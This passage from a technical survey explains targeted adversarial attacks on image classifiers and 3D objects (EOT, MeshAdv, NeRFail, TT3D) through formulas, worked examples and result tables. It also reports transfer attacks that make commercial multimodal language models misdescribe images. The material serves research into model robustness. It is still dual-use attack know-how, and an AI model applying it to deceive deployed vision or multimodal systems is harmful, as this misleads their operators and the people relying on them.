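| Logit | Raise the target's logit | 22.8% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| CFM | Mix in features of unaltered images | 54.2% | 46.0% | 21.6% |
| Everywhere | Attack many parts of the image at once | 64.2% | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| M3D | Train a generator against two models | 89.2% | 60.5% | 32.5% |
| L2T | Vary how the image is transformed | 80.5% | 84.3% | 41.5% |

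Wang and colleagues call Everywhere the best of the attacks that transform the image, but L2T does much better in their own results, even though its designers meant it for untargeted attacks. Their results are also hard to compare with older ones. With the same type of surrogate, the logit attack succeeds 22.8% of the time on VGG-16 in their tests and 62.7% of the time in Zhao and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights, which were trained on more varied images and are harder to attack. In their tests, the logit attack succeeded only 57.2% of the time on the surrogate itself.

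ViT is consistently the hardest model in the table to attack. *Everywhere Attack* (2025), the paper behind the third method, also found the transformers ViT and PiT much more resistant than Visformer, another transformer, but did not explain the difference. Visformer may be easier to attack because its convolutional layers make it more similar to the usual surrogates.

Attacks on commercial systems have improved much more. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the logit attack made Google Cloud Vision include the target, or something close to it, among its labels for 18 of 100 images. More recently, researchers have attacked multimodal language models, which take images and text as input and answer in words. These models have no fixed list of classes, so the attacker picks a target picture, and the attack succeeds if the model describes the altered image as if it were the target picture.

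In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial models this way, without querying any of them during the search. Their surrogates were three versions of CLIP, an open model that places pictures and captions in a shared space, where a photograph lies close to text that describes it. The attack moves the altered image towards the target picture and its caption in that space. Earlier attacks of this type used only CLIP's final layer. To counter overfitting, Nie and colleagues use several late layers, switch off random parts of the surrogates at each step, and penalise changes that work on one surrogate but not on another. Without the random switching-off, the average over six of the models fell from 81.4% to 71.2%.

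Across all ten, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 36.2% for M-Attack, a 2025 method that used the same surrogates. The rates were 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. More reasoning did not protect the models. On GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high effort.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports rates of up to 93% on GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also without querying the victim. The method hides parts of an image from an open model and records how the model's description changes, to find the areas that most affect it. The search then concentrates its changes on those areas. When the attacker can query the victim itself in this way, the best rate rises to 97%.

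The test for commercial models is looser than the one for ViT, so these percentages don't mean that commercial models are easier to fool. In Nie and colleagues' study, a language model compares the victim's captions for the altered image and the target picture, and any similarity score above 0.5 counts as a success. Many captions can meet that standard, whereas a classifier has to pick one label out of 1,000. Still, captions seldom match by chance, since two older attacks averaged only 2.1% and 0.6% on the same test. When Nie and colleagues halved the limit on the size of the change to 8 out of 255, the average success rate over six commercial models dropped from 81.4% to 47.7%.

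## How can one texture fool a classifier from many angles?

An object looks different from every side, so a single texture has to raise the classifier's score for the target class in thousands of pictures. The usual way to find such a texture is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues presented in 2018 and used to make the printed baseball. The attacker's program repeatedly renders the object from random views and adjusts the texture to raise the average score.

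### The objective

As before, $t$ stands for everything that turns a texture into a picture, such as the pose, the camera distance, the light and the background. The attacker chooses a distribution $T$ of such transformations and looks for the altered texture $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda \,\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \rVert_2\Big]$$

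The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}$ means the average over random draws from $T$. The subscript in $y_t$ stands for "target", not the transformation $t$. The first term rewards a high probability for the target class. The second penalises the visible difference between a picture of the altered object and a matching picture of the original. LAB is a colour space in which equal distances look about equally large to people. A higher $\lambda$ puts more weight on keeping the object's original look and less on the attack.

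No program can average over every possible view, so EOT uses a sample. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 renderings at each step. Computing a new pose is slow, so they reused up to 32 poses from the previous step and added at least 8 new ones. Even so, the search sees at least 8,000 new poses every 1,000 steps, so it can't easily settle on a texture that works from only a few angles.

### From texture to picture and back

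At a fixed pose, a simple renderer reduces to $Mx + b$, where the table $M$ depends on the object's geometry and the light but not on the texture's colours. Take a texture with two points, of brightness 0.2 and 0.8, and a picture with three pixels. The first pixel shows only the first point, the second shows an equal mix of both, and the third shows a background of brightness 0.9:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 0.9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.5 \\ 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

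If the object turns until the first point is out of sight, the first column of $M$ becomes all zeros. If the light on the object dims by half, every entry of $M$ halves.

The program multiplies the classifier's gradient by the table's transpose, $M^\top$, to carry it back to the texture. A texture point whose column in $M$ is all zeros therefore gets no gradient from that view.

Different views can push the same point in opposite directions. Suppose that a point supplies 50% of a pixel's colour in a front view, where the pixel's gradient is 1.2, and 40% of a pixel's colour in a side view, where the gradient is −0.5. The point's gradients are then $0.5 \times 1.2 = +0.6$ and $0.4 \times (-0.5) = -0.2$. Brightening the point helps the attack from the front and harms it from the side. The average is

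$$\frac{0.6 + (-0.2)}{2} = +0.2$$

so the program brightens the point. With a step size of 0.1, the brightness rises by 0.02. The target's log-probability rises by about 0.012 in the front view and falls by about 0.004 in the side view, for an average gain of 0.004.

The attack can still succeed from the side, because the side view also depends on many other points, most of which may not involve a conflict. The logarithm in the objective also helps, because its gradient shrinks with the factor $1 - p_t$, as in cross-entropy. If the front view started with a target probability near zero and has now reached 0.99, its gradient of 0.6 falls to about 0.006, other things being equal. The average becomes −0.097, and the next step darkens the point. The shrinking gradient hurts transfer, but here it helps by shifting the search towards the views where the attack still fails.

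More recent papers on adversarial camouflage try to correct weaknesses in plain averaging over views. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) points out that opposed gradients partly cancel, while gradients from many similar views add up to too large a step. Its method ranks the views by how poorly the attack performs in each, starts with the worst, and makes the gradients perpendicular to one another so that they neither cancel nor reinforce each other.

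Many attacks include a penalty that smooths the whole texture at every step, but the gradient from the classifier reaches only the visible part, so the smoothing can erase a useful pattern while it is out of sight. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) addresses this by taking visibility into account in each update. The LAB penalty in EOT avoids the problem because it compares rendered pictures and so, like the gradient, ignores hidden points. The 2026 paper also blanks out random blocks of the texture during the search, so that the attack doesn't depend on a few small spots that something might cover in the real world.

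EOT is still used. *Tex3D* (2026), a study of textures that mislead robots, applies it by adding random changes in pose, distance, brightness, contrast and blur to a separate multi-view search.

### What EOT achieved

Athalye and colleagues first tried EOT on 1,000 flat images, each with a random target. The transformations were fairly mild, with rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way and small changes in size, brightness and position. InceptionV3 assigned the target label to 96.4% of the transformed images.

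"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested ten 3D models, including a barrel, a dog, a sofa and a taxi, with 20 random target labels for each. Each of the 200 pairs of object and target was rendered from 100 random poses. On average, the InceptionV3 classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of views and the correct label in only 1.1%. The target-label rate had a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points across pairs, as most pairs scored above the average and a few scored far below it.

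The researchers tried four values of $\lambda$ for each pair. They say they kept the smallest value that gave more than 90% success on a separate set of 100 views. This may be a slip, because the largest such value would have made the change least visible.

The distribution was widened for the printed objects to imitate real-world conditions. The simulated light could halve or double the brightness. To cover printing errors, the red, green and blue values could each vary by up to 30%, with a further shift up or down. Each print was then photographed 100 times.

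| Printed object and target | Target label | Another wrong label | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

After "rifle", the classifier most often labeled the turtle "revolver", followed by "holster" and "assault rifle". At least two of these labels would also work for an attacker who wanted to cause a false weapons alarm, so the strict rate of 82% probably understates how useful the turtle is for that purpose.

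The attack worked on physical prints even though the simulation was only a rough copy of the real world. However, the researchers tested only two objects, each with one target, and chose the camera positions by walking around them rather than at random. It is impossible to tell whether the difference in results between the turtle and the ball comes from the shapes, the targets or the quality of the prints.

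### Why a wider range needs a larger change

Athalye and colleagues observe that fooling a classifier across rotations of up to 30 degrees takes a smaller change than fooling it across rotation, shifting and resizing together. This is partly because a texture that works throughout a wide range also works throughout any narrower range inside it, so the wide range needs at least as large a change as the narrow one.

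How much larger it has to be depends on how well the views agree. Suppose that the same patch of the object is visible in two views, and that in each view the target's logit has to gain an amount $m$ on its strongest rival. Treat the classifier as linear for small changes, let both gradients of this gain have length $g$, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. The smallest change $\delta$ that works in both views then has the size

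$$\lVert \delta \rVert = \frac{m}{g} \sqrt{\frac{2}{1 + \cos\theta}}$$

If the gradients point the same way, adding the second view requires no larger change to the texture. If they are at right angles, the change has to be 1.41 times as large, and at 120 degrees it has to be twice as large. The required change grows without limit as the gradients approach opposite directions, and when they are exactly opposite, no texture satisfies both views.

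Views from opposite sides of an object are an exception because they share no part of the surface. The attacker has to alter more of the surface, but each picture shows only one side, so the visible change per picture need not grow. Since EOT penalises only visible changes, the penalty rises mainly when overlapping views require different changes to the same patch.

In the experiments, the average visible change per pixel was about 100 times as large for the 3D objects as for the flat images. This is only a loose comparison, since the two tests used different pictures and different ways of choosing $\lambda$, but a larger change for the 3D objects is expected. Some distributions of transformations are too wide for EOT. The paper's extreme example is a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which would leave no trace of the texture.

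### Changing the shape instead of the colours

EOT does not change an object's shape. In *MeshAdv*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018) altered either the vertices or the colours of a mesh. They started with single-coloured objects, such as aeroplanes and chairs, which people recognise by shape. They reasoned that a pattern on a plain surface might reveal the attack, whereas a slight dent might not.

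Moving a vertex changes $M$ itself, so the simple formula $Mx + b$ is no longer enough. The renderer has to compute how each pixel depends on the vertex positions. One effect is on shading. With one light, the renderer in *MeshAdv* colours triangle $i$ as

$$c_i = t_i \big(a + \ell \max(d \cdot n_i, 0)\big)$$

where $t_i$ is the triangle's own colour, $a$ the general background light, $\ell$ the strength of the lamp, $d$ the direction of the lamp and $n_i$ the direction in which the triangle faces. With no background light and a lamp at 60 degrees to that direction, the triangle has half its full brightness, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. If the attacker moves a vertex so that the triangle tilts 5 degrees towards the lamp, the cosine rises to about 0.57 and the triangle becomes 15% brighter. The attacker has changed the pixels without painting anything.

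Moving a vertex also shifts the object's outline, which is harder to handle because a pixel at the edge jumps from the background colour to the object's colour, and a sudden jump has no useful gradient. Xiao and colleagues used Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, a program that approximates the jump with a gradual change. *Can 3D Adversarial Logos Cloak Humans?* (2020) uses the same program to carry gradients from pictures of a person back to a logo on their clothes.

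The search in *MeshAdv* adds two losses. One is the cross-entropy for the target class, and the other keeps the surface smooth:

$$L_{smooth} = \sum_i \sum_{q \in N(i)} \lVert \Delta v_i - \Delta v_q \rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta v_i$ is the distance and direction that vertex $i$ has moved, and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. If two neighbours both move outwards by 0.3, the pair adds nothing to the penalty. If one moves outwards by 0.3 and the other inwards by 0.3, the pair adds 0.36. The attacker can therefore bend a whole region gently, but the term penalises spikes. The search made its biggest changes at sharply curved parts close to the camera, such as edges, where a small movement greatly alters the shading.

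Xiao and colleagues tested seven kinds of object, each with 72 combinations of camera and lighting, and tried to make a classifier mistake each kind for each of the other six. From a single fixed view, the attack succeeded at least 98.6% of the time on both DenseNet and Inception-v3, even for the hardest targets, whether it changed the object's shape or its colours. They also showed the results to 49 people for two seconds each and asked them to choose between the true class and the target. People chose correctly in 99.3% of trials. This is good evidence that the objects were still recognisable, but choosing between "aeroplane" and "bicycle" doesn't test whether anyone noticed the change.

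They also made shapes for several views at once and tested them on 20 new views from the same range of horizontal angles. The table gives the targeted success rates.

| Views used in the search | 15° range | 35° range | 60° range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

The success rate rose with more views in every range and always fell when the range widened. One reason for the fall is that the same number of views leaves bigger gaps in a wider range, but the gaps can't explain all of it. Ten views over 60 degrees are about 6 degrees apart, closer together than five views over 35 degrees, yet their success rate was lower (38% against 45%). The wider range seems to be harder in itself, which fits the argument about conflicting gradients.

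EOT did much better by changing colours, reaching 83.4% with the object turned in any direction. This doesn't prove that changing colours works better, because the two methods used different objects and EOT keeps sampling new poses, while *MeshAdv* used at most 15.

In *MeshAdv*, Xiao and colleagues use "transfer" to mean transfer to another renderer, not to another classifier. They re-rendered their altered shapes in Mitsuba, a photorealistic renderer, with the same camera and lights, and gave the pictures to the classifier that had supplied the gradients. As with transfer between classifiers, a wrong label was much easier to preserve than a chosen one. The classifier still made a mistake about 60% of the time, but the targeted attack "barely transfers". The simpler renderer used for the attack ignores shadows and light that bounces between surfaces, and these differences were evidently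 enough to lose the target.

The researchers had more success when they prepared for the change of renderer. They estimated the camera position from the object's outline and the lighting from the picture, then varied both estimates at random during the search, much as EOT would. When they rendered an aeroplane made this way in Mitsuba, the classifier labelled it "hammerhead", a kind of shark. They report only this one example, without a success rate.

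### One surface or many photographs

Some attacks described as "multi-view" don't alter an object at all. They alter photographs of it. Green, Ergezer and Zeybey (2024), in *Targeted View-Invariant Adversarial Perturbations for 3D Object Recognition*, computed one noise pattern and added it to pictures of objects from different angles. (An earlier version of the method, in *One Noise to Rule Them All* (2024), was untargeted.) For a texture $x$, the difference from EOT is where the change $\delta$ enters:

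$$\text{EOT: } f\big(M_v(x + \delta) + b_v\big) \qquad\qquad \text{image noise: } f\big(M_v x + b_v + \delta\big)$$

In EOT, the change is part of the object's surface, so it turns with the object, gets smaller with distance and disappears when it faces away from the camera. Image noise stays at the same place in the picture however the object moves. An attacker has to add the noise after the camera takes the picture, so the method's suggested use against a security camera would require access to the camera's output.

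Green and colleagues used 1,210 rendered pictures of 121 objects, half to make the noise and half to test it, with MobileNetV2 as the only classifier. At the best noise strength, the average probability of the target was 0.76 on unseen views, compared with 0.29 for a standard iterative attack. At the lowest strength, the average was 0.73 on the pictures used in the search but only 0.09 on unseen ones. The paper's abstract mentions top-1 accuracies above 95%, but the average target probability passed 0.95 only on pictures used in the search. The researchers present working with flat pictures as an alternative to 3D attacks that needs less computation. It does need less, but it is a different attack because nobody could print the result on an object.

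*NeRFail* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural radiance field (NeRF), a model fitted to photographs that gives a density and a colour for every point in space. For each pixel in a few chosen photographs, the method finds the point on the object that the pixel shows and stores the pixel's adversarial noise at that point. For a new photograph, it calculates each pixel's noise from the nearest stored points. The noise therefore stays on the same parts of the object from different angles, but the attacker still has to add it to each photograph separately.

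The researchers then fitted a new NeRF to the altered photographs and checked whether its renderings also fooled the classifier. The table gives untargeted success rates on Inception v3.

| How the attacker makes the noise | Attacked photographs | Unseen photographs | Renderings from the fresh NeRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each photograph | 59.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| One pattern for all photographs | 46.8% | 28.3% | 2.9% |
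| Tied to points on the object | 72.6% | 71.5% | 66.5% |

The 0.0% is unsurprising, since noise made for one photograph isn't meant for any other. A NeRF has to fit all the photographs with one object, so noise that lands on a different part of the surface in each photograph probably averages out. On ViT, a single pattern for all photographs fooled the classifier in 97.3% of unseen photographs. But the pattern wasn't a property of the object, and it worked in only 2.2% of the fresh NeRF's renderings (last column).

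Targeted results varied widely with the target label. With noise tied to the object, the classifier labelled a Lego model "drums" in 86% of unseen photographs, "hotdog" in 52% and "materials" in 1%. Jiang and colleagues had trained the classifiers on only eight objects, which made them easier to push toward a chosen label than an ImageNet model.

The researchers also varied how many photographs they took the stored points from. With their main method, the untargeted success rate on unseen photographs rose from 19% with two photographs to 38% with three, then fell to 33% with four. They suspect the drop occurred because the views conflicted. But a simpler version kept improving, from 47% to 58% to 64%, so conflict between views may not be the cause.

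*Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) applies the image-level approach to a model that reconstructs 3D scenes. It trains a generator to disrupt the model by making geometrically consistent changes to a whole set of photographs at once.

### Other angles and other models

Success over many views holds only for the kinds of view the attacker sampled. Athalye and colleagues state that EOT gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution. Their simulated objects could turn in any direction, but the camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a difference of 20%. When a driver approaches a stop sign from 45 metres to 4 metres, the distance changes more than tenfold. Fine parts of a pattern blur together at a greater distance, so a texture that the attacker optimised only at close range may stop working. *MeshAdv* doesn't show whether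 success extends to angles outside the sampled range either, because its unseen views all came from inside the range used in the search.

Because the objective rewards average performance, a texture can do well overall and still fail throughout a narrow band of angles, even within the range. Someone walking past the object would hardly notice the failure, but a classifier using a fixed camera in that band would never be fooled.

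A texture that fools one classifier from many angles won't necessarily fool another, and Athalye and colleagues tested only InceptionV3. Averaging over views discourages patterns that work only from one angle, but it doesn't directly discourage patterns that work only on one classifier. An attacker could also average over several classifiers, as Liu and colleagues did with flat images. Byun and colleagues' results suggest that varied views may also indirectly help an attack transfer to other classifiers.

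For directly altered meshes, though, varied views are not enough to make an attack transfer to other classifiers. Huang and colleagues tested a strengthened version of *MeshAdv* that fooled its surrogate from nearly every angle but hardly ever produced the target label on another classifier. They blame overfitting to the surrogate, which is easy when the search can change thousands of vertex colours directly.

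## How does TT3D turn a few photographs into an adversarial object?

TT3D fits a neural radiance field (NeRF) to pictures of the object and extracts a mesh from it. Changing the mesh's vertex colours directly leads to overfitting, so Huang and colleagues instead adjust the parameters of the part of the NeRF that supplies those colours.

### Fitting a NeRF to pictures

A NeRF is a function that takes a point in space and a viewing direction, and returns a colour and a density:

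$$F: (\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{d}) \to (\mathbf{c}, \sigma)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the point, $\mathbf{d}$ the direction, $\mathbf{c}$ the colour and $\sigma$ the density, which is near zero in empty space and high where there is something solid. To compute one pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera through that pixel and evaluates the function at a series of points along it. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, give the colour of the pixel as

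$$\hat{C} = \sum_{m} T_m \, \alpha_m \, \mathbf{c}_m, \qquad \alpha_m = 1 - e^{-\sigma_m \delta_m}, \qquad T_m = e^{-\sum_{j<m} \sigma_j \delta_j}$$

where $\delta_m$ is the distance from point $m$ to the next one. The factor $\alpha_m$ is how much of the view the point blocks, and $T_m$ is how much of it the points in front have left open.

For example, three points 0.1 apart might have densities of 0, 5 and 50. The nearest is empty and adds nothing. The middle one has a brightness of 0.8 and blocks 39% of the view, so it adds 0.315. The farthest has a brightness of 0.3 and blocks nearly all of the remaining 61%, so it adds 0.181. The pixel's brightness is the sum, about 0.50.

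If the photograph shows 0.30 at that pixel, the NeRF is wrong, and the program adjusts the NeRF's parameters to reduce the squared difference. It could make the middle point darker or more transparent, and a single photograph isn't enough to determine which is correct. The method needs several views because a second camera sees the same points along different rays, which rules out many of the arrangements that fit the first picture. It also needs the camera's position for each view, because the position determines which points a ray passes through.

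In the original design, one neural network represents the whole scene, and the program has to run it at every point on every ray, which is slow. Grid-based NeRFs keep most of the information in a feature grid, a 3D table of learned numbers. To look up a point, the program takes the numbers stored at the eight surrounding grid corners and blends them according to distance. A small multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network with only a few layers, turns the result into a density or a colour. Huang and colleagues describe a version with a separate grid and MLP for each:

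$$\sigma = M_{geo}\big(G_{geo}(\mathbf{x})\big), \qquad \mathbf{c} = M_{tex}\big(G_{tex}(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

The subscript "geo" stands for geometry and "tex" for texture. Because the two are separate, the attacker can change the colours without changing the shape. The colour formula also no longer includes the viewing direction, so each point on the surface has the same colour from every side, as it would on a real printed object.

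TT3D builds on Instant-NGP, a fast NeRF that combines grids of several resolutions and saves memory by letting different corners of the finer grids share an entry. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports a 160-fold speed-up for an attack that searches for misleading camera angles, compared with an earlier method that used an ordinary NeRF. The newer attack changed the search as well as the NeRF, so the grids account for only part of the speed-up.

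### How many photographs are "a few"?

Huang and colleagues list "few multi-view images" as the input to TT3D but don't say how many in the paper or its supplement. The objects came from IM3D, a dataset by Ruan and colleagues, who don't give the number of pictures per object in their paper or its appendix either. "Few" could mean ten or a hundred, which would matter to somebody trying to photograph an object unnoticed.

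The pictures were computer renderings rather than ordinary photographs. IM3D contains 1,000 synthetic objects from 100 ImageNet classes, which Ruan and colleagues rendered in Blender, a 3D graphics program, from camera positions on the upper hemisphere. Huang and colleagues used 100 of these objects from 30 classes. Each one already existed as a 3D model, so the tests do not include objects without one, the case in which TT3D is most useful to an attacker.

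Blender supplied the exact camera positions. With real photographs, the attacker would also have to estimate them, usually by matching details between pictures. There is no obvious reason real photographs wouldn't work, since the NeRF doesn't use the underlying 3D models, but blur, changing light and errors in the camera positions would probably make the reconstruction worse.

For the rendered pictures the reconstruction is very accurate. Ruan and colleagues measure it by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For brightness values between 0 and 1, this is

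$$\text{PSNR} = -20 \log_{10} e$$

where $e$ is the root-mean-square error per pixel value. A PSNR of 40 means an error of 0.01, or about 2.6 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. About four-fifths of the IM3D classes average more than 40. Apples do best with 48.85, an error of less than one step, and traffic lights worst with 28.82, an error of about nine. Street signs and bows also score low, perhaps because of their thin parts. In TT3D's own tests, the reconstructions averaged 39.00 before Huang and colleagues attacked them.

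### From density to triangles

A 3D printer needs a surface, but a NeRF represents an object's shape only as a density that rises from almost nothing outside the object to a high value inside. Converting the NeRF to a mesh provides a surface and also makes gradients much less demanding to compute. Rendering a whole picture through a NeRF while tracking gradients takes so much memory that Ruan and colleagues, in their search for misleading camera angles, estimated the gradients from 100 random samples at each step instead of computing them exactly.

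TT3D extracts the mesh with marching cubes, a standard computer graphics algorithm. The algorithm divides space into small cubes, reads the density at the eight corners of each, and marks a corner as inside the object if its density exceeds a chosen threshold and outside otherwise. If all eight corners of a cube are on the same side, the algorithm draws nothing there. Otherwise the surface passes through the cube, and the algorithm looks up which triangles to draw in a fixed table that covers all $2^8 = 256$ patterns of inside and outside corners.

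The vertices of the triangles lie on those edges of the cube that run from an inside corner to an outside one. Interpolation gives the exact spot. If the densities at the two ends of an edge are $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ and the threshold is $s$, the vertex lies at the fraction

$$\frac{s - \sigma_a}{\sigma_b - \sigma_a}$$

of the way from $a$ to $b$. With densities of 4 and 14 and a threshold of 10, that is 60% of the way. Neighbouring cubes share their edges and therefore their vertices, so the triangles join up into a continuous surface. Smaller cubes give a finer mesh, and parts of the object that are thinner than a cube can disappear.

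The resulting mesh is only an approximation. *Delicate Textured Mesh Recovery from NeRF via Adaptive Surface Refinement* (2023), a paper on ordinary 3D reconstruction, addresses the difficulty of extracting an accurate surface from a NeRF without losing picture quality. Its method, NeRF2Mesh, starts from a coarse mesh and moves the vertices to reduce the differences between its renderings and the photographs. It also splits triangles where the surface is complicated and merges them where it is simple. TT3D also moves vertices, but it does so to raise the target's score, and it never splits or merges triangles.

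To colour the mesh, TT3D looks up each vertex in the colour part of the NeRF:

$$\mathcal{T} = \{\, M_{tex}(G_{tex}(\mathbf{x})) \;:\; \mathbf{x} \in \mathcal{V} \,\}$$

As before, $\mathcal{V}$ is the list of vertex positions and $\mathcal{T}$ is the list of vertex colours. An ordinary mesh stores $\mathcal{T}$ as independent numbers, but TT3D computes it from the grid and the MLP, so changing either one recolours the mesh.

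### The objective

The search looks for the vertex positions $\mathcal{V}^*$, colour-grid entries $\Theta_G^*$ and colour-MLP weights $\Theta_M^*$ that solve

$$\min_{\mathcal{V}^*,\, \Theta_G^*,\, \Theta_M^*} \; \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[L_{CE}\big(\hat{I}_v(\mathcal{M}_{adv}),\, y^*\big)\Big] + \beta \, R(\mathcal{M}_{adv}, \mathcal{M})$$

Here $\hat{I}_v(\mathcal{M}_{adv})$ is a picture of the altered mesh from the random viewpoint $v$, $y^*$ is the target class, and $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss. $R$ penalizes departing from the original mesh $\mathcal{M}$ or distorting the surface. Huang and colleagues set its weight, $\beta$, to 1,000.

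| Part | What it determines | Does the attack change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shape grid and shape MLP | Density, from which marching cubes builds the mesh | No |
| Colour grid and colour MLP | Colour at every point | Yes |
| Vertex positions | The shape of the mesh | Yes |
| Vertex colours | The colours in the rendered picture | Only through the colour grid and MLP |
| List of triangles | Which vertices join up | No |

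They leave the list of triangles alone to avoid serious distortions. Reconnecting the vertices could tear the surface or fold it through itself.

At each step, the program computes the vertex colours from the grid and the MLP, and draws the mesh from random viewpoints with Nvdiffrast, a differentiable renderer. The surrogate model classifies the pictures. The program then propagates the gradient back from the pixels to the vertex positions and colours, and from the colours through the MLP to the grid. Finally, it slightly adjusts the vertex positions, the MLP's weights and the grid's values.

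As with flat images, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks once the surrogate is confident. TT3D also penalizes departures from the object's original look, and this penalty does not fade in the same way. The search therefore tends to settle where the cross-entropy and the penalty balance, which leaves the target's logit lower than it could be. The gradient of a logit loss would not shrink, so the object might transfer better but look more visibly changed. Huang and colleagues do not compare the two losses.

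### Why the search does not change vertex colours directly

The effect of working through the NeRF is easiest to see on a very small object. In this example, a strip of surface has five vertices in a row, and the colour grid has three entries, located at the first, third and fifth vertices. The entries hold 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, and the vertices at those points take the same values. The second and fourth vertices lie halfway between entries and take the average, so the five values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. A single weight of 1.5 replaces the MLP and multiplies these values to give vertex brightnesses of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6.

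The table shows how the brightness of each vertex changes when the attacker raises one number by 0.1.

| Number raised by 0.1 | Vertex 1 | Vertex 2 | Vertex 3 | Vertex 4 | Vertex 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of vertex 3 | 0 | 0 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle grid entry | 0 | +0.075 | +0.15 | +0.075 | 0 |
| Weight | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.04 |

Changing a vertex colour affects one point on the object. Changing a grid entry affects every surface point in the eight grid cells that meet at that entry's corner, and changing an MLP weight can shift the colours of the whole object.

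This makes some patterns harder to produce than others. Suppose that the surrogate's target score would rise if the five vertices became alternately brighter and darker, so that the gradients on their colours are +1, −1, +1, −1 and +1. An attacker who edits the colours directly can simply paint these stripes. For the middle grid entry, the gradient is

$$1.5 \times \big(0.5 \times (-1) + 1 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1)\big) = 0$$

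so the search leaves the entry as it is. The two outer entries get a gradient of 0.75 each. If all five vertices had a gradient of +1 instead, the middle entry would get 3 and the outer ones 2.25.

For a small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient, the target score rises by roughly

$$\Delta z \approx \eta \, \lVert J^\top g \rVert^2$$

where $g$ is the list of gradients on the vertex colours and $J$ is the table of how much each colour depends on each number that the attacker adjusts. When the attacker adjusts the colours themselves, the formula gives $5\eta$ for both patterns. When the attacker adjusts the three grid entries, it gives about $1.1\eta$ for the stripes and $19.1\eta$ for the uniform change, which is 17 times as much. The search through the grid therefore strongly favours changes that neighbouring points agree on.

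Huang and colleagues describe the NeRF parameters as a form of regularisation, a restriction that prevents overfitting. Changes made through the colour grid and the MLP have to be coordinated, which makes them more likely to fool other models too. Speckles that differ from one vertex to the next are more likely to be peculiar to one classifier. Results with flat images also suggest this, since the recognisable features that help targeted attacks transfer cover many neighbouring pixels.

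Huang and colleagues are less convincing when they blame the failure of direct colouring on the "high-dimensional mesh space", with its thousands of points. Feature grids like those of Instant-NGP often hold millions of numbers, so moving the attack into the NeRF probably increases the number of dimensions. The stripes in the example are impossible only because its grid is coarser than its mesh. A real NeRF has to reproduce the fine detail in the photographs, so it can also represent fine noise. The NeRF changes how easily the search reaches each pattern, because coordinated changes grow faster than isolated ones, as in the calculation above.

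Huang and colleagues also write that the attack reaches both the "foundational feature level" and the "decision-making" layers of the network. That network is the NeRF, whose colour MLP only sets the colour of each point, so altering it does not change the classifier. A simpler reason for changing both the grid and the MLP is that the grid controls local patterns and the MLP controls how all of them turn into colour. When they tested changing each part separately, both versions transferred far better than direct colouring, but not as well as the combination.

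### Why the shape changes happen on the mesh

TT3D could also change the object's shape through the shape grid and the shape MLP. Huang and colleagues decided against this because altering these parameters deformed the object badly, and because a small change to the shape MLP can raise or lower the density everywhere, which could open holes in a thin part or leave lumps floating beside the object.

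The other reason is time, because the shape penalties compare the altered mesh with the original, and the program would have to run marching cubes repeatedly during the search to convert the current density into a mesh. Another difficulty, which the paper doesn't mention, is that marching cubes switches to a different pattern of triangles when the density at a cube's corner crosses the threshold, so vertices appear or vanish. The new mesh then has no simple correspondence with the old one, and the gradient doesn't capture this abrupt change.

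Huang and colleagues call direct editing of the vertex positions a compromise. The search can again move each vertex on its own, so the shape lacks the protection that the grid gives the colours, and the method relies on penalties to keep the shape natural. The risk is limited because the shape contributes less to the attack than the colours do. They found that changing only the shape, while keeping it natural, hardly ever produced a chosen label, but that it helped somewhat when combined with colour changes.

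### The four penalties

The penalty $R$ is a weighted sum of four terms:

$$R = \lambda_1 R_{rgb} + \lambda_2 R_{cd} + \lambda_3 R_{lap} + \lambda_4 R_{edge}$$

The image difference $R_{rgb}$ compares pictures of the altered and the original mesh from the same viewpoints:

$$R_{rgb} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{v} \big| \hat{I}_v(\mathcal{M}_{adv}) - \hat{I}_v(\mathcal{M}) \big|^2$$

where $N$ is the number of viewpoints. Like the penalty in EOT, it ignores parts of the surface that nobody can see in the picture. Unlike that penalty, it uses plain red, green and blue values instead of the LAB colour space, so a change that people notice easily can cost the same as one they would barely see.

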